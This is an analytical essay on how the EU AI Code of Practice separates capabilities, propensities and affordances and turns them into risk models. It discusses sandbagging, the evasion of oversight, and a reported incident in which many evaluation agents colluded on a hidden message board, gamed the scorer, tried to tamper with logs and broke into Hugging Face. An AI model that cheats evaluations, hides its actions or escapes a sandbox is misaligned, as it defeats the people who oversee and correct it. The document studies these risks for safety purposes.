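In Harding and Sharadin's sense, a model "tries" to add two numbers if adding them is the best explanation of its output, so the definition doesn't assume that the model has a will. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would fail this test. Its answer to the original question is correct by coincidence, so it isn't evidence that the model can add.

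Tendency and circumstance are therefore both part of the definition of ability, but only hypothetically. A model can have an ability that it never tries to use, in conditions that nobody has yet created. This suggests a fairly clean way to put the Code's three questions about, say, fraud:

- **Capability:** are there conditions in which the model would reliably succeed at fraud if it tried?
- **Propensity:** how often does it try in the conditions in which people use it?
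- **Affordance:** what are those conditions?

Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting a model's "propensity to try" when people care how often the model will do something in practice. The question about affordances extends their account.

The account works well for safeguards. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer, the model and filter together can't deliver one. The model keeps its general ability to produce such answers and lacks only the ability to deliver them in that deployment. The provider still has good reason to record the capability, because a thief who steals the model's files can run them without the filter.

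The boundary between a model and its conditions is largely a convention. Harding and Sharadin count only the parameters and architecture as the model, though they think especially complex scaffolding can create a new one. The Code treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model. One evaluator could therefore count a web browser as part of the model while another counts it as part of the conditions. Either convention can work, but readers need to know which one each provider used before they can compare results.

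A model that never attempts a task poses a harder problem. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think we would probably say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One fix they consider is to require that some action leading to the result be "practically available" to the model. They measure availability by the probability that the model produces text that counts as the action. But that probability is itself a tendency, so on this version a model's abilities depend partly on its propensities. The case is hypothetical for now, because jailbreaks and retraining still get around safety training.

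### Can researchers measure them separately?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have made the best formal attempt so far to separate propensities from capabilities. They measured propensities with easy questions, which largely keeps ability from affecting the results. They then tested whether propensities helped to predict success on six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exam questions. To do this, they compared predictors that used only ratings of the abilities each question demands with predictors that also used ratings of the propensities it calls for.

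On benchmarks that the predictors had not seen in training, adding propensities raised the average AUC (where guessing scores 0.5) by 0.019 and helped for 10 of the 12 models. On familiar benchmarks the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from chance. Propensities therefore add some information to the ability ratings, but not much for exam questions. The researchers expect propensities to matter more when agents do long tasks or interact with others, which would be more relevant to the Code, but they haven't tested this.

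In one experiment, they prompted Llama 3.2 to become more willing to answer questions beyond its knowledge, but its measured tendency stayed on the cautious side. They could not tell whether the model resisted the instruction or lacked the ability to follow it, so the result did not separate propensity from capability.

Propensities are also hard to separate from one another. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the Code as a reason to study propensities and provide questions for 28 of them, from risk aversion to the need for power. They designed each question to measure only one propensity. As a check, a language model estimated the range of propensity levels at which the intended answer to each of 8,374 questions would be right. Its estimate matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and was within one step at both ends,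 on a seven-step scale, for 83.2%.

However, the rater judged each question only for the propensity it was meant to test, so the check can't show that a question about the need for power is unaffected by, say, competitiveness. Romero and colleagues also haven't yet used the battery to measure any AI system, so it is more a promising set of materials than evidence that the separation works.

### Why one test result can have several explanations

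A model's harness affects what it can do, as GPT-6 Astra's results with different harnesses showed. Apollo Research's definitions account for this by tying capabilities to sets of affordances, and Harding and Sharadin similarly define them relative to conditions. A provider can then state precisely what its model can do with a given harness, but it can be much less sure what the model *can't* do, because someone may soon build a better harness.

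A tendency can also hide an ability. If a model succeeds only when it tries, its test score is a product:

score = share of runs in which it tries × success rate when it tries

A model that always tries a task and succeeds a fifth of the time scores 20%, and so does a model that succeeds in 80% of its attempts but tries in only a quarter of its runs. The second model could be much more dangerous, since someone may find a prompt that makes it try every time.

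Harding and Sharadin propose discarding the runs in which the model didn't try and judging its ability from the rest. This works for open refusals but may fail for sandbagging. For example, a model could work out every sum correctly and then add one. Its answers would change with the numbers and stay the same when the wording changed, so it would pass the test for trying, and the evaluator would conclude that it is bad at arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't settle every case and that researchers may have to examine a model's internal workings. If the model underperforms only when it recognises a test, making the test look like real work may also help.

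Fine-tuning makes capabilities and propensities harder to separate because it can change both at once. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something, since it alters the model relatively little and is easy to undo. The small amount of retraining that stopped a Llama model from refusing harmful requests fits this view, because it is unlikely to have taught the model much about causing harm. Other fine-tuning does teach new skills, and in the experiments on emergent misalignment it also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks.

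This matters because the Code suggests fine-tuning as one elicitation technique. If a model can design a toxin only after fine-tuning, the evaluators may have either revealed the skill or created it. Harding and Sharadin suggest considering how much computing power the fine-tuning took. If it took very little, the model probably had the ability already. By that measure, the models that withstood long retraining on biological threats came much closer to lacking the ability than the Llama model did. Because the answer is a matter of degree, it is awkward to record under a heading such as "capability".

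### Can a provider say how much each source contributed?

Even perfect measurements wouldn't always show how much of a risk came from each source. Take an invented example in which the hospital's purchasing model might make a fraudulent payment. Let *a* be the probability that it gets the opportunity, *p* the probability that it tries if it has the opportunity, and *c* the probability that it succeeds if it tries:

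probability of harm = c × p × a

Suppose an update to the model and a change in its permissions double all three.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (*c*) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Propensity (*p*) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Affordance (*a*) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of harm | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The probability of harm has risen by 0.007, from 0.001 to 0.008. If capability changes first, it raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.002, which is 0.001 of the rise. If it changes last, after the other two factors have doubled, it raises the probability from 0.004 to 0.008, which is 0.004 of the rise. The improvement in capability is the same in both cases, so no single share of the rise belongs to capability alone, just as no particular part of a room's floor area comes from its length.

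An averaging rule can still produce one number. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It considers every order in which the contributors could join and averages what each one adds. Three factors can change in six orders. Capability comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two, so its share is:

(2 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.002 + 2 × 0.004) / 6 ≈ 0.0023

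Propensity and affordance get the same share because they also doubled, and the three shares add up to 0.007.

Shapley's rule produces shares that always add up to the total, and nobody can inflate one by choosing a convenient order. But the shares don't show which source to fix. If the hospital restored the model's old permissions, *a* would return to 0.5 and the probability of harm would fall from 0.008 to 0.004. This reduction of 0.004 is much larger than the affordance's share of 0.0023. Reversing either of the other changes instead would achieve the same reduction, so the choice depends on which is cheapest and most reliable to reverse.

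The shares also depend on how many factors the provider counts. If it treats propensity and affordance as one factor, there are only two possible orders, and capability's share becomes (0.001 + 0.004) / 2 = 0.0025. The difference is small here, but it comes only from how the provider grouped the sources, since the model and the hospital haven't changed.

A provider could avoid the problem of order by using ratios, since each change doubles the risk whenever it happens. Ratios are less helpful when one decision affects several factors. A better payment tool, for example, might give the model more opportunities and make its attempts more likely to succeed. The provider would then want to know the tool's effect, and would learn little by dividing it between "affordance" and "capability".

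### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises.

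According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used the board, although each ran in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Within four hours, they developed a way to cheat throughout the evaluation. They then worked for days to get the scorer to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. By METR's count, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

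The table below sorts these events under the Code's headings. The sorting is an interpretation, not a finding of the investigators.

| What the agents did | Capability | Propensity | Affordance or other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated in the evaluation | offensive cyber | misalignment with human intent | a test that they could cheat |
| Coordinated for days | operating autonomously; long-horizon planning | "colluding" | a shared channel; many agents running at once |
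| Tried to tamper with logs | evading human oversight | using capabilities in harmful ways | logs that they could try to alter |
| Broke into Hugging Face | offensive cyber | lawlessness | a route out of the sandboxes; weaknesses in Hugging Face's defences |

Every row has an entry in every column. The break-in would probably not have happened if any one of the skill, the inclination or the route out had been missing, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

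The evidence for the propensity column is weaker than for the other two. A successful break-in proves that the agents could do it with the tools they had, and that the sandboxes failed to contain them. It shows less about their general tendencies, because they were taking a hacking test. Greenblatt's description of how the agents tried to fool the scorer suggests that they tended to pursue a high score by any means, which is different from a general tendency to attack companies. A provider would need to know which of these tendencies its model had before trying to train it away.

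METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions after incidents like this one. According to The Decoder, they would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Code's lists can prompt these questions, but answering them requires experiments and access to training records.

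The incident also shows a limit of multiplying three separate numbers. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each agent had a one-in-1,000 chance of starting such an attack on its own. The chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents would start one is:

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

Once one agent has started an attack, a shared channel lets others join. They may be much more willing to join an attack than to start one, so the channel changes their behaviour as well as their opportunities. At least one agent, however, reportedly judged another's activity malicious and decided not to take part. A provider that tested its agents one at a time could find only the rare tendency to start an attack and miss the more common tendency to join one.

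### Does the division need to be clean?

Overlap between the lists doesn't matter for finding risks. A provider that considers deception under two headings may repeat some work, but considering it under only one may mean missing much of the problem. Gaps between the lists are therefore a bigger problem than overlaps. The shared message board, for instance, could have come up under access to tools, interactions with other AI systems or "colluding", and any of these would have been enough to make someone ask whether the agents could communicate.

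Choosing a remedy takes more precision, because remedies for different sources fail in different ways. Stronger sandboxes might have prevented the break-in, but the agents would have been just as inclined to cheat. Retraining might reduce that inclination, or it might only teach the agents to hide it. Weakening a model's hacking skills would also make it less useful to the security teams that use it to find flaws.

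A provider can compare such remedies by changing one thing at a time. It could rerun the evaluation in a secure copy of the environment without a shared channel, then restore the channel and use a retrained model. The three lists help the provider choose what to vary, even if they overlap. The UK AI Security Institute's tests in July were a rough version of this comparison, because all seven models had internet access but one took most of the unsanctioned actions. However, the models may have differed in their abilities as well as their tendencies.

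The boundaries matter most for risk tiers, which must refer to capabilities but need not refer to propensities. A provider could therefore put a dangerous model in too low a tier if it mistakes a propensity not to do a task for an inability to do it. If a model fails a dangerous task and the provider can't tell which of these is the cause, it is safer to assume that the model has the capability until better evidence shows otherwise.

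## How does a provider turn risk sources into a risk model?

The Code's procedure begins with a list of things that could go wrong and ends with a decision on whether to proceed with a model. In between, the provider must use what it knows about capabilities, propensities and affordances to estimate how probable and how severe a harm would be. Signatories must complete the whole procedure at least once before placing a model on the market. The table lists the steps that Samwald and colleagues set out and what these risk sources contribute to each.

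| Measure | What the signatory does | What the sources contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | lists possible risks and identifies the systemic ones | reasons to suspect a risk |
| 2.2 | writes scenarios | the conditions that must hold for harm to happen |
| 3.1 and 3.2 | gathers information and tests the model | a list of what to look up and test |
| 3.3 | models the pathways to harm | the links in each pathway |
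| 3.4 | estimates probability and severity | most of the numbers |
| 4.1 | compares the result with its own criteria | capabilities define the tiers, and propensities may help to |
| 4.2 | decides whether to proceed | places where a safeguard could work |

### From a list of risks to scenarios

When signatories list possible risks under Measure 2.1, they also consider incidents and near misses involving similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. They recognise in a recital to the Code that they should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research. A provider whose user numbers double every six months should therefore consider the risks of having four times as many users in a year.

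Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk but provides no template. For example, a criminal gang might use a model to infect a hospital's network with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. This requires a model that can help with the attack (a capability), does help when asked (a propensity), and is accessible to the gang (an affordance). By writing the scenario down, the provider can see which of these it still has to investigate.

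Choosing among the many possible scenarios is harder. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their categories for cyber-attacks produce 560 combinations, so they keep those that are plausible, have been common, or are likely to change most with AI. They acknowledge that this favours familiar scenarios over new ones, such as an AI agent acting as the attacker. They thought this might be justified for the following 12 months, because new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the total. About seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This is a good reason for providers to include at least a few scenarios that have no precedent, although one incident doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

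### What to look up and what to test

Much of a scenario depends on factors unrelated to the model, such as how many gangs attack hospitals and how often they succeed. Signatories gather outside information under Measure 3.1, such as past incident data, which can help them estimate these. The tests under Measure 3.2 then examine the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects".

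The scenario is a better guide to what needs testing than the words "and/or", which a provider could read as permission to test only capabilities. If the provider's case for safety depends on the model refusing to help criminals, the provider needs evidence about refusals. Signatories must also include open-ended testing, which is useful because tests designed around a scenario will mostly find what its writers had already imagined.

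### A worked example

Risk modelling, under Measure 3.3, means specifying the pathways by which a risk could materialise. Murray, Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from engineering called fault tree analysis, which starts from the harm and works backwards through everything that had to happen first. For misuse by criminals, they multiply four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

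If an attack has several necessary steps, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a ransomware gang has a 50% chance of getting into a hospital's network, then a 40% chance of spreading through it, and then a 25% chance of locking the files:

without the model: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%

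The model helps gangs write more convincing emails, which raises their chance of getting in to 80%, but it doesn't help with the other steps:

with the model: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 8%

Gangs make 400 attempts a year. They ask the model for help in 100 of these, and it complies in 40. Each successful attack costs €10 million.

extra successful attacks = 40 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 1.2 a year

extra damage = 1.2 × €10 million = €12 million a year

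Without the model, the gangs would have succeeded 20 times and done €200 million of damage. The €12 million is the damage the model adds.

| Invented number | Main source it represents |
|---|---|
| 400 attempts a year | the number and motivation of malicious actors (affordances and other sources) |
| 100 attempts that involve the model | release strategy and number of users (affordances and other sources) |
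| 40 in which the model complies | the model's tendency to help with harmful requests (propensity), and how easily users get around its guardrails (affordances and other sources) |
| 5% success without the model | how well hospitals defend themselves (affordances and other sources) |
| rise from 5% to 8% | offensive cyber capability |
| €10 million per attack | how vulnerable hospitals are to disruption (affordances and other sources) |

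Now suppose the provider publishes the model's weights and someone removes the refusals. The model helps in all 100 attempts:

extra successful attacks = 100 × 0.03 = 3 a year

extra damage = 3 × €10 million = €30 million a year

The added risk is two and a half times as high, although the model's capabilities haven't changed. The true increase could be larger, because a free model without refusals might attract new criminals. Another 50 attempts with an 8% chance of success would add four attacks and €40 million, more than the previous estimate.

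### Where the estimates are weakest

The number of attempts that involve the model is probably the least reliable estimate. A provider can count suspicious requests to its own servers, but it can't see what happens on other people's computers, and gangs don't report their attempts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out that victims often stay silent to protect their reputations, and that failed attacks leave even less public evidence.

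The compliance figure is easier to measure but easy to misinterpret. If the model complies with 40% of requests and a gang tries three times, the gang's chance of getting help at least once is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so it overstates the chance if the model refuses some requests however often anyone asks. A provider should still test what happens when people persist.

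The effect of the model's capability depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the chance of success with the model is really 7%, the extra damage is €8 million, and if it is 9%, the extra damage is €16 million. Even if attacks cost €10 million on average, an occasional one could cost €1 billion. The damage may also spread beyond one hospital, because cyber-attacks can cascade across connected systems, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out.

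### What published risk models have found

Both papers by Murray and his co-authors come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The second paper applies the method to nine types of cyber-attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

To turn a test score into a probability, the researchers asked experts how likely a gang would be to succeed at a given step of an attack if it used a model that could reliably complete a given benchmark task but nothing harder. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited answered such questions for one ransomware scenario, then discussed and revised their answers. For the other scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to simulate five different experts. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the ranges these experts had given to produce a range for the total risk.

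In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in late 2025 raised the estimated risk. None of the four factors was consistently the main reason for the increase. In some scenarios AI mostly made attacks more likely to succeed, while in others it mostly affected the number of attackers or the damage. A provider that looks only at whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed could therefore miss much of the added risk.

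The figures are unreliable. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. In two scenarios, the best AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI than those used for attacks without it. Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

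There is some evidence that expert review catches bad inputs. When the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, he objected to all three. But this was one person checking a few numbers about attacks without AI, a subject he had experience with. Nobody has comparable experience of what a much more capable model would let criminals do.

The cyber models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous capabilities, as in the €30 million case in the worked example, where the refusals are gone. A provider that wants its risk estimate to reflect the AI model's refusals would have to add a factor for them and support it with tests.

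Other methods need fewer precise numbers. Murray and colleagues describe one by Wisakanto and co-authors that places probabilities in broad bands, and another by Rodriguez and co-authors that measures how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps in an attack. The Code allows for this variety because Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate both probability and severity but accepts a label such as "moderate".

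Numerical predictions are useful because they can be proved wrong. If a provider predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, it knows it has to revise its model. It would learn much less from having predicted a "significant" increase. But a single figure such as €12 million looks more certain than it is, so a provider should report a range and explain which assumptions affect it most.

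### Why are risk tiers based on capabilities?

For each of the four specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that their model hasn't reached. For other systemic risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Signatories must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, and "may additionally incorporate" propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. The measure doesn't mention affordances here, although a risk estimate can include them.

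Providers have good reasons to put capabilities first. Other people can often change a model's tendencies and circumstances with little effort, by removing its refusals or connecting it to new tools, and a provider that bases its tiers on capabilities is prepared for such changes. Capabilities are also easier to establish than tendencies, whose measured rates depend heavily on the test scenarios. And because benchmark scores tend to follow trends, a provider can prepare safeguards before its next model reaches a tier.

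The main drawback, as the worked example shows, is that the model is in the same capability tier whether it adds €12 million or €30 million of damage a year. This fits poorly with the Code's Glossary, which describes a tier as corresponding to "a certain level of systemic risk". Murray and colleagues object that capability thresholds can't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the reduction is enough. Capabilities that each fall below a threshold may also be dangerous together.

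These objections are not decisive, because the tier alone does not determine whether a provider can proceed. Signatories must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must take the rest of their analysis into account. Reaching a tier can therefore prompt a closer look at propensities and affordances. Capabilities are a good basis for deciding when to take that closer look if the danger is misuse, but a worse one if the danger comes from what the model does unprompted.

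The Code also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Signatories set their own limits and justify them to the AI Office. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

### The safety margin and the decision

Signatories must leave a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin must allow for errors in the assessment, safeguards that fail, and changes in the sources of risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment.

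Suppose the provider in the example, in addition to its tiers, sets a limit of €20 million a year on the extra damage it will accept. Its estimate of €12 million appears to be well below that limit.

| What changes | Calculation | Extra damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 × 0.03 × €10 million | €12 million |
| Success with the model rises to 9% | 40 × 0.04 × €10 million | €16 million |
| The model complies in 60 attempts | 60 × 0.03 × €10 million | €18 million |
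| Both | 60 × 0.04 × €10 million | €24 million |

Either change alone stays within the limit, but the two together exceed it. A provider that checks each source separately could therefore choose too small a margin. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but gives no formula for its size.

Some errors affect many estimates at once. If evaluators fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every scenario that relies on those tests will look safer than it is. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter in their models if they included it explicitly. It should therefore get a larger share of the margin than, say, uncertainty about the average cost of an attack.

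If the risks aren't acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires more safeguards and another round of assessment. The risk model helps signatories choose the safeguards. Halving either the number of gangs with access or the rate at which the AI model complies would reduce the extra damage to €6 million, but limiting access by vetting customers still works when someone discovers a new jailbreak.

The Model Report must include the risk estimates and compare the risks with safeguards in place to those of the fully elicited model. In the example, the AI Office would see roughly €12 million next to €30 million. This is one of the more useful disclosures in the Code because the gap shows how much the provider's case depends on its safeguards.

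### Forecasts and manipulation scenarios

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may take other providers' estimates into account.

The Signatory Taskforce discussed such forecasts at its third meeting on 27 March 2026. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered combining different companies' estimates into a regularly updated industry-wide view. That could reveal when one company's forecast is unusually optimistic. But companies can have the same blind spots, and a forecast of capabilities doesn't show how future models will tend to behave or who will have access to them.

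Participants in the meeting also discussed how to define realistic scenarios for harmful manipulation, such as those involving chatbots, applications or widely distributed AI-generated content. The same persuasive ability can do harm in different ways. A chatbot might change someone's mind over weeks of conversation, so a provider would have to test long exchanges. A campaign that posts a million comments depends more on scale, so a provider could learn more from studying how cheaply the model produces them and whether platforms detect them.

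Severity is harder to estimate for manipulation than for ransomware, because a hospital can add up its losses after an attack, but there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on a distorted election. Murray and colleagues believe their method also applies to manipulation, but they have tested it in depth only on cyber-attacks. CADE reports that further work should refine the approaches presented at the meeting, so signatories don't yet have a settled method to rely on.

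### Loss of control

Gangs attacked hospitals before they had AI, so a provider can estimate how much its model adds to the risk of such attacks. Murray and colleagues note that there is no baseline for loss of control, which could not happen before AI models existed. The provider has to estimate the whole risk, with no long record of similar events to check the estimate against.

The pathway also starts differently, because no criminal has to ask for help. One simple version is:

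successful evasions per year = opportunities × chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents built on a model do a million jobs a year in which they could try to evade human oversight, and that a fifth of their attempts would succeed.

| How often the model tries | Attempts a year | Successful evasions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 job in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.2 |
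| 1 job in 100,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 job in 10,000 | 100 | 20 |

Propensity has a much larger effect here than in the ransomware example. In that example, the model already complied in 40 of 100 attempts, so even if it always complied, the added risk would be only two and a half times as large. Here the provider may not know the rate to within a factor of 100. Even 30,000 clean test runs would be compatible with a rate of one in 10,000, which would mean 20 successful evasions a year. If the model can recognise tests, the true rate could be higher.

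Incidents from 2026 provide some evidence but not a usable base rate. The Claude models that gained unauthorised access to real systems were taking hacking tests, and a model that manages a company's calendar may behave quite differently.

Capability tiers are still useful for loss of control while models are too weak to evade oversight, since the last factor in the formula is then close to zero. Once a model can evade oversight, the provider's case has to rest on how rarely the model tries to and how well people and software monitor it. The provider should then include propensities in its tiers, which the Code allows but doesn't require.

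### When a source changes

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. A material change in any of the three kinds of source (capabilities, propensities or affordances) is one example of such grounds, and the Code mentions further training, additional tools and more computing power as possible causes. New uses, serious incidents and better test methods can also make an update necessary.

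The timing depends on who caused the change. If a provider gives its model access to hospitals' payment systems, and this undermines the earlier justification, it must repeat the full assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. If customers find a dangerous new use, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to do this after it learns of the problem. The distinction is fair because the provider controls the timing of only the first kind of change.

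A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if none of the three kinds of source has changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe for every systemic risk identified.

### Relief for "similarly safe" models

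Appendix 2 lets signatories skip some assessment work when their model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed a full assessment with acceptable results, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

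- The signatory foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in capabilities, propensities, affordances, safeguards or design could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

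A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluations for that risk. The signatory must still identify risks and run the benchmarks, since it can't otherwise show that the model meets the conditions.

The relief makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model. It is riskier for a model that has been trained further, because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves without raising its benchmark scores. The condition on propensities covers only *known* differences, so a provider that never looked for new tendencies might claim to know of none. The Code limits this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to account for missing information. A provider would have better evidence that the two models behave similarly if it also ran the same behavioural tests on both.

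A reference model can lose its status, for example if an incident shows that its risks were not acceptable after all. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it had skipped.

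## Do existing tests and providers' reports cover all three kinds of source?

AI companies routinely test their models on benchmarks, which are public sets of questions that make scores easy to compare. If benchmarks covered the Code's sources of risk, a provider could take much of its evidence from results it already had. *Bench-2-CoP*, published in August 2025, compared six well-known benchmarks with the Code's lists of these sources. Most of the questions concerned three propensities, and several of the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control had no questions about them.

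### What common benchmarks test

The researchers reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They left out tests of coding and mathematics and chose five that could be relevant to the Code's lists, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

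That is too many to sort by hand, so the team used an AI model. Human experts first labelled 597 questions with every capability and propensity that each one tests. Three AI models then labelled the same questions, and the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the full set. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

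If two raters agree 90% of the time and chance alone would produce 60%, κ is 0.75. Gemini's κ was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

The researchers worked with 13 capabilities and nine propensities, one fewer of each than the Code. They left out capabilities to infringe fundamental rights and treated misalignment with intent and misalignment with values as one propensity. The table shows the six sources with the most coverage. One question can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column gives each benchmark equal weight, which keeps MMLU from dominating.

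| Source | List | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | propensities | 104,640 | 54% | 62% |
| Discriminatory bias | propensities | 56,249 | 29% | 17% |
| Lack of performance reliability | propensities | 36,258 | 19% | 31% |
| Processing several modalities | capabilities | 9,502 | 5% | 8% |
| Deploying capabilities in harmful ways | propensities | 1,857 | 1% | 12% |
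| Long-horizon planning | capabilities | 851 | 0.4% | 3% |

Every other source accounts for less than 1% by either measure. Only 31 questions test offensive cyber capabilities, 17 test knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five test autonomy. Five sources have no questions at all:

- evading human oversight
- self-replicating, self-improving or modifying its implementation environment
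- automating AI research and development
- colluding with other AI systems
- mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems

Even the higher figures overstate coverage. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where almost any factual question counts because a wrong answer might be a hallucination. MMLU also supplies most of the questions on processing several modalities, although it is text-only and describes things like diagrams in words. The misalignment questions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, so a misaligned model could answer them correctly.

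The 12% for deploying capabilities in harmful ways is probably a mistake. It comes almost entirely from Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemini gave this label to 1,852 of the 2,500 questions, exactly as many as it labelled for hallucination. Three-quarters of these expert exam questions seem unlikely to test whether a model uses its abilities harmfully. Gemini's high overall agreement with the experts could hide this error, because only 30 of the 597 questions they checked came from this benchmark.

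The check also reveals little about sources that few questions cover. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern weapons, a random sample of 597 has about a 5% chance of including one, so the experts could hardly test whether Gemini recognises such questions. The counts of zero are still believable, because an exam question involves no overseer for a model to evade and no other AI system for it to collude with.

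*Bench-2-CoP* did not sort questions by affordance, and evaluators could learn little about most affordances from an exam question, because its wording is the same whether the model has ten users or ten million.

### From sources to the four named risks

To see how well the benchmarks cover the Code's four named risks, the researchers worked out plausible pathways to each risk, matched sources to those pathways, and added up the questions on those sources.

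| Risk | Sources matched to it | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | hallucination; bias; manipulating, persuading or deceiving; several modalities; misalignment | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | knowledge of these threats; deploying capabilities in harmful ways; lawlessness; learning new tasks | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | offensive cyber; using tools; lawlessness; power-seeking; autonomy | 1,595 | 0.8% |
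| Loss of control | autonomy; self-reasoning; evading oversight; self-replication; AI research; misalignment; power-seeking | 844 | 0.4% |

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading. A question labelled for both hallucination and bias counts twice in the total. More importantly, only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The rest count only because the researchers treated false statements and bias as parts of manipulation. A model skilled at manipulation could get every fact right and show no bias in a test, so common benchmarks don't cover this risk much better than the others.

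### Newer and less public tests

*Bench-2-CoP* examined only the benchmarks that companies commonly mention in public. It acknowledges that companies also arrange specialised and often confidential evaluations with organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Researchers have since published tests for some of the sources those benchmarks missed. For example, PropensityBench includes scenarios on coordination between AI systems, and METR has measured how well models do AI research. RepliBench, which tests for self-replication, was already available. Mis-coordination is still a clear gap.

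*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), a later study, put more varied tests under the same four headings, testing 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. The researchers rewrote each request in several ways and excluded results on the original wording from the scores, because models may have seen the published items in training. They also placed each request in a simulated deployment, with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish the task. The simulation covers a small part of what the Code means by affordances.

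Higher scores mean safer behaviour. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when only a model's worst result on each item counted. Some of that drop may come from faulty rewriting, since a human checker judged that only 83% of the sampled changes preserved the original harm.

Users of the study's public dashboard can also choose how much a model's capability should count against it:

overall score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

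Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is a general capability score from 0 to 100, and *w* is the weight the user gives to capability. Take two invented models:

| | Safety (*s*) | Capability (*c*) | Overall score, *w* = 0 | Overall score, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 80 | 57 |
| Model B | 60 | 20 | 60 | 69 |

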